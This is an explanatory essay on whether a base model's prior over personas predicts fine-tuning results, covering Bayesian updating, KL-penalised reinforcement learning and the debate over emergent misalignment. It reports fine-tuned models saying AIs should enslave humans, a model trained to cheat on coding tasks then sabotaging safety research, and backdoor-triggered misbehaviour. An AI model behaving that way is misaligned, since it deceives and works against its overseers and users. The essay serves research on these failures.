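# Measuring which characters a language model favours before it is fine-tuned

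## Base models, characters and what a prior over them means

Companies build chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT by training a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict how documents continue, using an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on conversations so that it answers requests helpfully and refuses harmful ones. A base model can continue text by nearly every sort of person, so it can write as many different characters. Some researchers think post-training mostly selects one of these characters and refines it. If they are right, the probability of each character in the base model should help predict the result of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.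 Testing this requires measuring those probabilities.

### Predicting text and drawing samples

A base model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Formally, a language model is just this conditional distribution, which *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) writes as $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes the model as assigning a probability to each possible completion of a prompt, with each call sampling one of them. Two calls with the same prompt will usually give different texts.

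The draw depends on a setting called temperature, $T$. The program draws a token with raw score $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(s/T)$. At $T = 1$ the draws follow the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens more strongly. For example, if two possible continuations have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the program draws them about 94% and 6% of the time at $T = 0.5$. Near zero it always takes the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. Measuring how often a character turns up therefore requires sampling at temperature 1 or correcting for a different temperature. Andreas produced the GPT-3 passages in his paper by greedy decoding, so they show what the model can write but can't be used to estimate how often it would write them.

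### Why prediction involves speakers

*The Persona Selection Model*, a paper from Anthropic (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), illustrates the link between prediction and character with a short story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job at Nexus Corp. She doesn't know that David has been after the same job for months. He has to choose between helping a friend and helping himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance.

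"Lukewarm" and "glowing" fit the grammar equally well, but David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it make "lukewarm" more likely. A predictor that tracked neither would assign probabilities poorly. Outside fiction, too, a model needs some representation of who is posting in a forum thread and what they want in order to continue the thread well.

Andreas tested the idea in a toy world where the right answer was known. He imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that its author believes. He trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles without labelling their authors' types. When he sampled from the model, 31% of the articles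 fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author. A linear classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the propositions generated were A-type. The model had therefore learned the author types from the text alone, roughly in their true proportions, and used them to generate text.

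Andreas reviews evidence that something similar happens with real text, which is much messier. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings, and found a single unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative. Setting the unit's value high or low changed the tone of the reviews the model generated. Tone is much narrower than character, though, and Andreas stresses that real models infer the states of authors only partially, which is why their samples sometimes contradict themselves within a few lines.

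Researchers call the characters that a model can imitate in this way personas. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) define a persona as the latent characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona under this definition, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) uses the word more loosely, for any consistent pattern of behaviour with a brief description, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic", and measures a persona by the fraction of sampled responses that show the pattern. Personas in this looser sense are easier to count, but a saboteur and a careless amateur might both give unsafe answers, and the count would not distinguish them.

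A persona is also distinct from the model. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals and beliefs to Linda and David, as one would to characters in a novel, but they are much more doubtful about attributing them to the network that produced the story.

### From a base model to the Assistant

A base model can serve as a crude chatbot without further training. A developer formats the input as a script, with a user's question followed by an empty turn for a speaker labelled "Assistant", and the model answers by continuing the script. The developer can steer the answer by putting more text before the question. Askell and colleagues, in 2021, used fourteen conversations in which the Assistant behaves helpfully, which makes another helpful reply the most likely continuation. The model is still only predicting text, and the Assistant at this stage is a character in a document.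 Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the longer post, calls the model's enactment of this character "pure roleplay".

Post-training then adjusts the network's parameters to bring the Assistant's replies closer to what the developer wants, making accurate and thoughtful replies more probable and harmful ones less so. It also supplies facts about the character. According to Marks and colleagues, one of the first is that the Assistant is an AI. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of chat models that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists in their base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

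Post-training also changes a model's predictions outside the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and cut it off just before the result. One task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, the other among those it least prefers. In their printed example, the chat model continued with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model typically put about half its probability on each side, as expected for a fair coin. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) replicates the effect on open-weight models. A chat model is therefore a poor substitute for its base model, even when continuing text that isn't the Assistant's.

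### The persona selection model and its ancestry

Marks and colleagues gave the name persona selection model (PSM) to an account in two steps:

1. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate diverse personas drawn from the entities in its training text: real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems.
2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one particular persona, the Assistant, and it is mainly this persona that users interact with.

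The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* is more explicitly about probability. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, which includes rival hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. In post-training, the training examples serve as evidence that shifts weight among these hypotheses, producing a posterior distribution. A user's messages can shift the weights again within a conversation. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the persona explains everything an AI assistant does, that post-training teaches no new abilities, or that the Assistant is one coherent character in all contexts. They also consider the stricter view that fine-tuning simply is conditioning in the sense of probability theory, and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

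They claim no originality for the general idea, and most of its parts are older. Andreas argued that a model trained only on text comes to represent the beliefs and aims of whoever probably wrote it. The pseudonymous writer janus, in the essay *Simulators* (2022), distinguished the model from the characters it simulates. *Janus' Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, interprets that essay as saying that a model punished for simulating bad characters starts to simulate good ones, and that the finished chatbot simulates only one character, the helpful, harmless and honest Assistant. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) treated language models as predictors and asked how developers might get safe and useful output by choosing what to condition them on. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described a chatbot's conversation as role play, so that people could use everyday psychological words for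 the character without applying them to the network.

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that the Assistant began as a badly underspecified character. Developers asked base models to write dialogue for a helpful AI when the training text contained no such dialogue, and later models filled in the character partly from what people had since written about chatbots. If that is right, the distribution over possible Assistants started out broad and changes from one generation of base models to the next, so a measurement on one base model may not apply to its successor.

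### The character prior

Marks and colleagues put no numbers on their distribution in the formal statement. The quantity that needs a number is

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{frame}),$$

the probability that a base model gives to a character in a stated context, before any fine-tuning. The frame is the text placed in front of the completion, which settles what kind of document the model is continuing and who is speaking. "Prior" is the statistician's word for a probability held before the evidence in question arrives. Here that evidence is the fine-tuning data.

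Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, come closest to this definition. They treat a base model as a mixture over speakers. In a simplified form of their equation, with a list of separate characters in place of a continuous range of speakers' states,

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{frame}) = \sum_k P(\text{character}_k \mid \text{frame}) \; P(\text{reply} \mid \text{character}_k, \text{frame}).$$

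As Andreas points out, a model begins a text with no fixed set of beliefs, and the speaker becomes more definite as each sampled token narrows the possibilities. One can picture the model choosing a speaker and then writing what that speaker would write, but this is not literally what happens.

Pretraining pushes a model's distribution towards that of the human text it learns from, so real human replies should be about as predictable to a well-trained base model as its own. Kang and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions (the same models after post-training to follow instructions) on five sets of conversations, including Reddit threads and chats between people and AI systems. Human replies were almost as predictable to the base models as their own, but much less predictable than their own to the instruction-tuned models. This supports the view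 that base models keep something like the mixture of speakers in human text and that post-training narrows it. The test scores utterances rather than characters, so it does not show that a base model gives any particular character the right weight.

The network's output gives only the probability of a piece of text, the left-hand side of the equation. If 10% of a model's replies in some frame are rude, a character who is always rude might have a prior of 10%, or a character who is rude one time in five might have a prior of 50%. Single replies cannot distinguish these cases, but longer samples can. If all the other characters are polite and the second character's rude replies are independent of each other, two rude replies in a row would occur 10% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second.

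A prior over characters always depends on a frame. In the toy encyclopedia, the three author types each have a probability of one third at the start of an article. Suppose, for simplicity, that the A and B propositions are equally numerous and do not overlap. After one A proposition, the B-type author is ruled out, the A-type has a probability of two thirds and the O-type one third. After a second A proposition, the A-type has a probability of four fifths and the O-type one fifth. Each of these distributions is the prior for a different opening, and none is the model's "real" prior over authors. An empty prompt is also a frame, "start of a document", and most documents do not start with an assistant answering a question.

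With real models the frame can matter even more. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat layout. The model continued the text as though it were part of a data file for a programming notebook, and wrote no poem. A claim that a base model gives the malicious assistant a probability of, say, 2% is therefore incomplete without the text that came before. The natural frame for testing the PSM is a dialogue between a user and an Assistant, laid out as in the fine-tuning data. That still leaves a choice of what text to include. A malicious Assistant would presumably be much less probable after Askell's fourteen helpful conversations than after a bare label.

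### What independent measurement requires

A prior can test the PSM only if the model's later behaviour could fail to match it. So researchers have to settle on its value before fine-tuning begins. If they infer a character's weight from the fine-tuned model's answers, that weight already includes the effect it is supposed to predict. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* reports that the rate at which a persona appears in one domain after fine-tuning is systematically related to its rate in others. This is useful to developers, but both rates are measured after fine-tuning, so neither gives the probability of the persona beforehand.

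Researchers must also measure the prior before they know how the fine-tuned model behaves. Once told that a model turned malicious after training on insecure code, most people could explain why malice was always the likely character. The frame and the list of characters must be fixed in advance too, because a researcher who chose the frame afterwards could probably find one whose prior fits. A measurement that meets these conditions gives a percentage for each listed character, in a named frame, from a named base model, and is dated before the fine-tuning run. The remaining questions are whether anyone can obtain such percentages and whether they predict fine-tuned behaviour.

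## The case that a measured prior would predict fine-tuned behaviour

On the most hopeful view, a character prior would predict the result of fine-tuning because fine-tuning is roughly Bayesian updating. It starts from the probability the base model gives each character and shifts probability towards the characters most likely to have produced the training examples. Anyone who knew the starting probabilities and how well each character fits the examples could calculate the result.

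### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Marks and colleagues call the strict form of this idea "fine-tuning = conditioning". Each training reply shifts weight toward the hypotheses about the author that predicted it and away from those that predicted the opposite. The fine-tuned model then continues text according to the revised distribution.

Conditioning means revising a probability distribution in light of an observation. A prompt such as Askell's fourteen helpful conversations conditions a base model without changing its parameters. If fine-tuning is also conditioning, training on similar conversations should have much the same effect, except that the evidence would be in the parameters instead of the prompt.

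Some evidence from inside the networks supports this. Marks and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Both prompts and fine-tuning moved the activity along these directions. This suggests that prompting and fine-tuning share a mechanism, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning shifts the weights by the amount probability theory requires.

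Marks and colleagues consider the strict claim too strong. If it were exactly true, a chat model would still be a pure predictor of text, with different expectations about who is writing. A pure predictor would presumably continue a list of instructions for making anthrax at least sometimes, but when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of such a list, outside any conversation, it always changed the subject immediately. A measured prior could still be useful if the claim is approximately true, provided the approximation is good enough to identify the most likely character.

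### Prior odds and evidence

Suppose developers fine-tune a base model on a set $D$ of $n$ examples, each with a prompt $x_i$ and a reply $y_i$, all in the same frame. Take two candidate characters, $A$ and $B$. If each character's replies are independent of each other once the prompts are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}.$$

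The left-hand side is the posterior odds of the two characters. The first factor on the right is their prior odds, which researchers would have to measure in the base model. The product is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the training replies are under each character. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log \frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + n\,\bar{\ell},$$

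where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log likelihood ratio per example. The prior term stays fixed, while the evidence term grows with the number of examples.

Marks and colleagues discuss the case of training a model to give incorrect answers to medical questions. Suppose, with numbers invented to illustrate the equation, that the base model gives a careful expert a probability of 95%, an ignorant Assistant 4% and a malicious one 1%. The expert would produce a given wrong answer 2% of the time, and each of the other two would produce it 50% of the time. After one training example, the probabilities are 43%, 45% and 11%. After two, they are 3%, 78% and 19%. After ten, the expert's probability is close to zero, and the other two are at 80% and 20%.

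The expert's much higher prior probability made almost no difference, because the expert fit the data so badly. The ignorant and malicious characters fit the data equally well, so their ratio is still 4 to 1, and no number of similar examples will change it. But they would behave very differently elsewhere. If someone asked for advice about a quarrel with a neighbour, the ignorant Assistant might give useless advice and the malicious one might give dangerous advice. We can only tell from the prior which of them the training is more likely to produce, so measuring it would help most here.

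"Equally well" is a demanding condition. Suppose the malicious character makes each training reply just 1% more probable than the ignorant character does. Over 1,000 examples, this multiplies its odds by about 21,000, which far outweighs the 4 to 1 prior against it. Over 20 examples, the same advantage multiplies its odds by only 1.2. In the strict version of the account, a prior therefore decides the outcome only when the characters fit the data almost identically or there are few training examples.

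Real networks may accumulate evidence more slowly than this. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the same sum of log prior odds and log likelihood ratio to prompting. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or narcissist, and measured how often its next answer matched. The match rate stayed low at first, rose sharply and then levelled off, as the equation predicts when the prior is strongly against the persona. Their model's predictions for held-out data correlated with Llama's actual probabilities at $r = 0.98$, averaged over five personas.

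In the model Bigelow and colleagues fitted, evidence grows as the number of examples raised to a power less than one. If fine-tuning behaved similarly, the prior would matter much more. With an exponent of one half, chosen only for illustration, 1,000 examples would count as about 32, and the 1% advantage per example would multiply the odds by 1.4 instead of 21,000. But they tested prompts rather than fine-tuning, and used models that were already post-trained. They also fitted their equation to the behaviour it describes, so the result shows that the equation has the right shape but doesn't show that a separately measured prior would give the right numbers.

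The equation also predicts how much training a character needs to overtake a rival. If each example is 20% more probable under the rarer character, a character that starts at 1% overtakes its rival after 26 examples, and one that starts at 0.01% does so after 51. Making the prior a hundred times smaller only doubles the training needed. A rough measurement of the prior may therefore be enough, since an error of a factor of two would shift the predicted crossing point by about four examples.

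### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Much of post-training has no example replies to serve as evidence. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Yet *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that one common version has an exact solution that closely resembles Bayes' rule.

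They begin with what happens when training maximises reward alone. The best possible model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie for first place, and everything else about the starting distribution is lost. To prevent this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

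where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the model in training, $r(y)$ the reward for reply $y$, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over replies generated by the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree, and large when the trained model often produces text that the starting model found very improbable.

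*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Setting the derivative for each reply's probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one, gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating both sides gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

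where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret $\pi_0$ as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. Two replies with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the starting model. If their rewards differ, the log odds shift by the difference divided by $\beta$, so a small penalty weight lets the reward override the prior and a large one preserves it.

The theorem is about replies, but it also applies to characters if the starting model really is a mixture of them. A character's new weight is then proportional to its old weight times the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the replies it would have given. Each character's own replies also shift towards higher-scoring ones, so the character that ends up with the most weight is a somewhat altered version of the one researchers measured. This fits the claim in the PSM that post-training refines the Assistant as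 well as selecting it.

The penalty weight strongly affects how common a behaviour can become if the base model almost never produces it. Suppose a kind of reply has a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while every other reply earns 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum raises its probability to about 2%. With $\beta = 0.05$, it raises it to more than 99%. A behaviour with a tiny prior needs more reward to become common, but only a prior of exactly zero rules it out. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum.

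Real training can fall well short of this optimum. The reward can only reinforce replies that the model generates, and 100,000 samples have about a 10% chance of including one of these million-to-one replies. A very low prior may therefore hold a behaviour back much more in practice than the formula implies. Korbak and colleagues also point out that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution.

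*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a trained model's score on the penalised objective is below the maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Suppose the optimum gives a malicious character 20%, and training drops that character entirely while keeping everything else in proportion. The divergence is only $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the model loses 0.022 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Training could easily stop with an error of that size. The formula for the optimum is therefore a better guide to which character will dominate than to the exact share of the others.

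It is also uncertain how much the penalty protects the prior in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes models towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this and needs careful tuning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. Early stopping keeps the model near its starting point but doesn't guarantee that it ends up at $\pi^*$.

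The theorem does not cover ordinary fine-tuning on example replies either. Korbak and colleagues describe this training as minimising the distance to the distribution of the training set, an objective with no term for the starting model. The prior can still have an influence, because training starts from the base model and usually ends long before that model's tendencies are erased. The training set also does not determine how the model should respond to prompts unlike those in the examples. But the objective does not require the model to favour characters in proportion to their prior odds when it responds to such prompts. Predicting that it will do so requires some account of what networks tend to learn.

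### Why training might reuse learned characters

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect that post-training draws on characters from pretraining. The first is that post-training may teach relatively little that is new. For example, a base model has seen both good and bad code and can write either, but it often writes bad code because that is the likelier continuation. Post-training can make good code more probable without teaching the model how to write it. In support, Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data. Marks and colleagues also cite a contrary result on chess puzzles and call the question very poorly understood.

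Their second reason is that simulating a character is an easy way to fit post-training data. The machinery that a base model uses to predict many kinds of speakers can also produce an assistant, once training has settled the assistant's goals and traits. Post-training is also narrow. Nearly all of it consists of dialogues between a user and an Assistant, and it doesn't train models to do things like emit strings that decode into the movements of a robot arm. It rewards conduct that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show, which is easy to produce for a network that already simulates such people.

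This argument depends on neural networks tending to adapt what they already have. Marks and colleagues compare this to the evolution of vertebrates, which modified one set of forelimb bones for many purposes instead of evolving new ones each time. They also cite more direct evidence from Wang and colleagues (2025), who studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning and found an internal feature that strongly controlled the harmful behaviour. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so fine-tuning had apparently reused an existing representation.

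These arguments make it likely that the candidate characters come from pretraining, but they are much weaker evidence about how fine-tuning chooses among them. A network could reuse a rare villain as readily as a common one if small changes to its parameters could reach both equally easily. The prior predicts which character fine-tuning selects only if characters that are more probable in the base model are also easier to select, and the forelimb analogy gives no reason to think they are.

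Marks and colleagues also expect the argument about how little post-training teaches to weaken as developers do more post-training, though their impression is that the PSM did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A prior measured on a base model is therefore most likely to predict the effects of a short fine-tuning run and least likely to predict the character of an assistant after extensive reinforcement learning.

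### What a measured prior would forecast

To predict the result of a particular fine-tuning run, researchers need both the prior and the likelihood, an estimate of how probable each character makes the training replies. They must fix the likelihood in advance, for the same reason that they fix the prior. They can then use the conditioning view to make several predictions that could turn out wrong.

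| Forecast | Observation that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Two characters that fit the training data equally well appear after fine-tuning in the same ratio as in the base model. | The rarer character repeatedly dominates. |
| When the data favour two rare characters equally strongly, the rarer one needs more examples to take over. | Both take over after the same amount of training, or the rarer one does so first. |
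| Raising a character's prior before fine-tuning makes it more common after the same fine-tuning. | The measured prior rises, but behaviour after fine-tuning stays the same. |
| Examples that every candidate would produce equally readily leave the mixture unchanged. | Such examples cause a broad change of character. |
| Behaviour that no candidate with appreciable weight would show stays rare after light training. | The behaviour quickly becomes common. |
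| Fine-tuning methods that fit the same data equally well produce the same mixture. | Two methods produce equal behaviour on the training topic but different behaviour elsewhere. |

The first forecast depends most directly on the measured number, since the likelihood cancels out. The second requires only the order of the two priors and roughly equal likelihoods, so a fairly crude measurement could be enough. For the third, Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of malign AI behaviour to pretraining data and got assistants that behaved worse after post-training. Descriptions of benign behaviour had the opposite effect. These results match the direction of the forecast, but testing it would also require measuring how much the prior changed.

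The fourth forecast fits an experiment in Anthropic's summary of the PSM. According to Marks and colleagues, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, these other behaviours disappeared. On the conditioning view, an obliging assistant and a malicious one would both cheat when asked, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the examples give little evidence about which of them is replying. However, the prior is the same in both experiments, so comparing them tests only the likelihood.

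There is already evidence for and against the last forecast. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on unsafe medical advice and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on other topics. When training updated all the layers, the rates for medical and do-it-yourself questions, after a standard transformation of the percentages, fell close to a single line across models and settings such as the learning rate ($R^2 = 0.97$). A single character gaining weight would produce this kind of pattern, because both rates would depend on its share. But when training updated only three layers, the slope depended on which three, falling from 0.63 for the first three to 0.37 for the last three. Once a model had learned the unsafe medical behaviour well, the behaviour spread less to other topics if training had updated only the last layers.

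Strict conditioning cannot explain this difference, since the examples and the starting model were the same. A defender could reply that training only a few layers stops the network from reaching the correct posterior, much as real reinforcement learning can miss its optimum. That reply is reasonable, but it limits the forecast to training methods that approximate the posterior well, and researchers would have to name those methods before seeing the results. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, so the problem does not affect every trait.

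There is some evidence that measurements taken before fine-tuning can predict how a model behaves afterwards. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including sycophancy and working the word "goblin" into every answer. Each model learned its behaviour under one of 15 system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

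Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance deliberately, by training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. Sycophancy learned afterwards under the playful prompt spread much further, and the gap between its rate under that prompt and under others fell from 26 percentage points to 6. Matching the playful prompt to other characters instead left gaps of 11 to 14 points, so some of the effect came from the extra training, regardless of the target character. They measured similarity between internal states in post-trained models, not the probability of a character in a base model. Their result makes it more plausible that fine-tuning is predictable from the starting model, but it doesn't show whether the character prior predicts it.

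## The objection that the account fits either outcome

Researchers already knew much of the evidence for the PSM when Marks and colleagues named the account in February 2026. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving harmfully in general. One reader of their post objected that the PSM would have explained the opposite result equally well. Nobody in the discussion had the numbers needed to settle that objection.

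### Training on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code containing a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to coding and had a judge model score many sampled answers to each. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In one example from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the chatbot was asked for three philosophical thoughts and replied that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them.

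The rate depends heavily on the questions. On a larger set that Betley and colleagues had fixed before testing, about 6% of the answers were misaligned. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Willison (2025), several other models show the effect too, with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showing it most strongly.

Three control models help to narrow down the cause:

- One trained on secure code gave essentially no misaligned answers, so coding data alone does not produce the effect.
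- Another trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a class on computer security. It also stayed benign, although the assistant's code was the same.
- The last trained on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. It accepted such requests far more often than the insecure-code model did, but behaved better on other tests of alignment.

The insecure-code model had therefore not simply lost its habit of refusing.

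Training on data other than insecure code can also make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues instructed a language model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, then trained another model on the sequences without the instruction. The sequences contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model also gave misaligned answers, though mainly when the format of the question resembled the training data. In a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, who worked on the paper, describes a model trained on data in which the assistant writes insecure code only when a trigger is present. That model gave misaligned answers outside coding only when the trigger was present.

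Marks and colleagues explain the main result by asking what sort of person would insert vulnerabilities into code without being asked. Such a person is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Training on the code gives characters like these more weight, and they answer other questions badly too. In the control, the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, which removes the implication of malice and would explain why that model stayed benign.

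### Archaic bird names

The same group later trained a model to give outdated names for bird species (*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, 2025). The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. It could say, for instance, that the United States has 38 states. According to the PSM, people who used these names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, so the training raises the probability that the Assistant lives then too.

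In another of their experiments, a model learned to respond like the good Terminator from the film *Terminator 2*. When told the year was 1984, when the original film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. The fine-tuning data included only the good Terminator, so the model must have learned about the evil one in pretraining.

### The argument over insecure code

The commenter pointed out that secure code is hard to write, and that most people who fail at it are poorly trained but mean well. If the model trained on insecure code had stayed benign, a defender of the PSM could therefore have said that training had correctly selected a well-meaning amateur. The commenter thought most of the post's empirical evidence had the same weakness, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

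Marks replied that the training data do not look like ordinary mistakes. In one example he picked at random, the user supplies an unfinished program for a telehealth app. The assistant completes it with code that decodes insurance data sent in by the app's users, using a Python function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples insert the command `chmod 777`, which lets anyone with an account on the computer read, change and run a file. Marks found it implausible that people who write such code unprompted are more distinctively well-meaning than malicious, sarcastic or edgy.

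The commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that untrained developers write code every day that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. Public code repositories are full of old programs and personal projects that nobody meant to be secure, the commenter said, and people use `chmod 777` to make an error message go away. Marks answered that the database example is unusually realistic for this dataset. Both were guessing how often careless programmers write such code. Someone could have estimated this by sampling code from a base model prompted with descriptions of different programmers, but neither cited such an estimate.

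They also disagreed about base rates. The commenter conceded that a malicious programmer may well be more likely than a careless one to write a given flaw, but argued that there are so many more careless programmers that they still write most insecure code. A model that stayed benign 99% of the time after training would then fit the PSM. Emergent misalignment would count against the PSM, because it would imply that nearly everyone who writes insecure code is malicious.

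The last step overestimates the effect. Most answers from the insecure-code model were not misaligned, even on the eight questions that gave the higher rate. Marks noted this and argued that the model should be compared with itself before fine-tuning. If the training data favour malice, malicious behaviour should become more common than it was, even if it remains rare.

In making this argument, Marks wrote that both of them agreed that a writer of insecure code is more likely to be malicious than not. The commenter had said the opposite. Marks's argument needs only a weaker premise, which the commenter accepted: that a malicious programmer is more likely to write such code than a careless one is,

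$$P(\text{insecure code} \mid \text{malicious}) > P(\text{insecure code} \mid \text{careless}).$$

This is enough to predict that malice will increase relative to carelessness, but not by how much. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, so almost any visible effect would have confirmed the prediction.

Marks also said that he would not have treated a benign result as strong evidence against the PSM. The experiment could still have tested the PSM, because a theory can gain more support from a surprising success than it loses from a failure. If emergent misalignment had a 30% chance under the PSM and a 3% chance under its rivals (both figures are invented), observing it would multiply the odds in favour of the PSM by ten, while a benign result would multiply them by about 0.7. But this works only if the 30% comes from the theory and not from knowing what happened.

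Some evidence suggests that the result was surprising. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes an account of a survey that Betley and colleagues ran before releasing the paper. Researchers judged how surprising each outcome would be on a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and they found the real results highly surprising. This supports the low figure for the rival views. It also suggests that few of these researchers were using a persona account that predicted the result, so the survey does not help establish the figure for the PSM.

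Marks added that emergent misalignment had persuaded him and others to take the persona view more seriously, so they had not gone looking for evidence to fit a conclusion they already held. The commenter replied that if emergent misalignment had not occurred, its absence would have persuaded Marks too. Marks's account of how he changed his mind is evidence of his honesty, but only a prediction written down before the result could rebut this objection, and we don't know what he would have predicted.

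The commenter conceded more about the bird names. To explain a model that stayed in the present, the account would need a sizeable group of modern people who use outdated bird names for fun. Some obscure group might qualify, because the internet is so much larger than the surviving text of the nineteenth century, but the commenter admitted that this was a stretch without a concrete example.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this case is easier to predict. Suppose modern speakers start out 10,000 times as probable as nineteenth-century ones, and that a modern speaker uses an archaic name in one answer in 1,000, while a nineteenth-century speaker does so in half of their answers. Each example with an archaic name then multiplies the odds in favour of the nineteenth-century speaker by 500, so after two examples that speaker leads by 25 to 1. If the initial odds against the nineteenth-century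 speaker were a hundred times greater, a third example would be enough. Rough guesses about the numbers all lead to the same prediction, unless some modern character, such as the commenter's imagined hobbyist, uses the old names just as consistently.

### A careless coder and a malicious one

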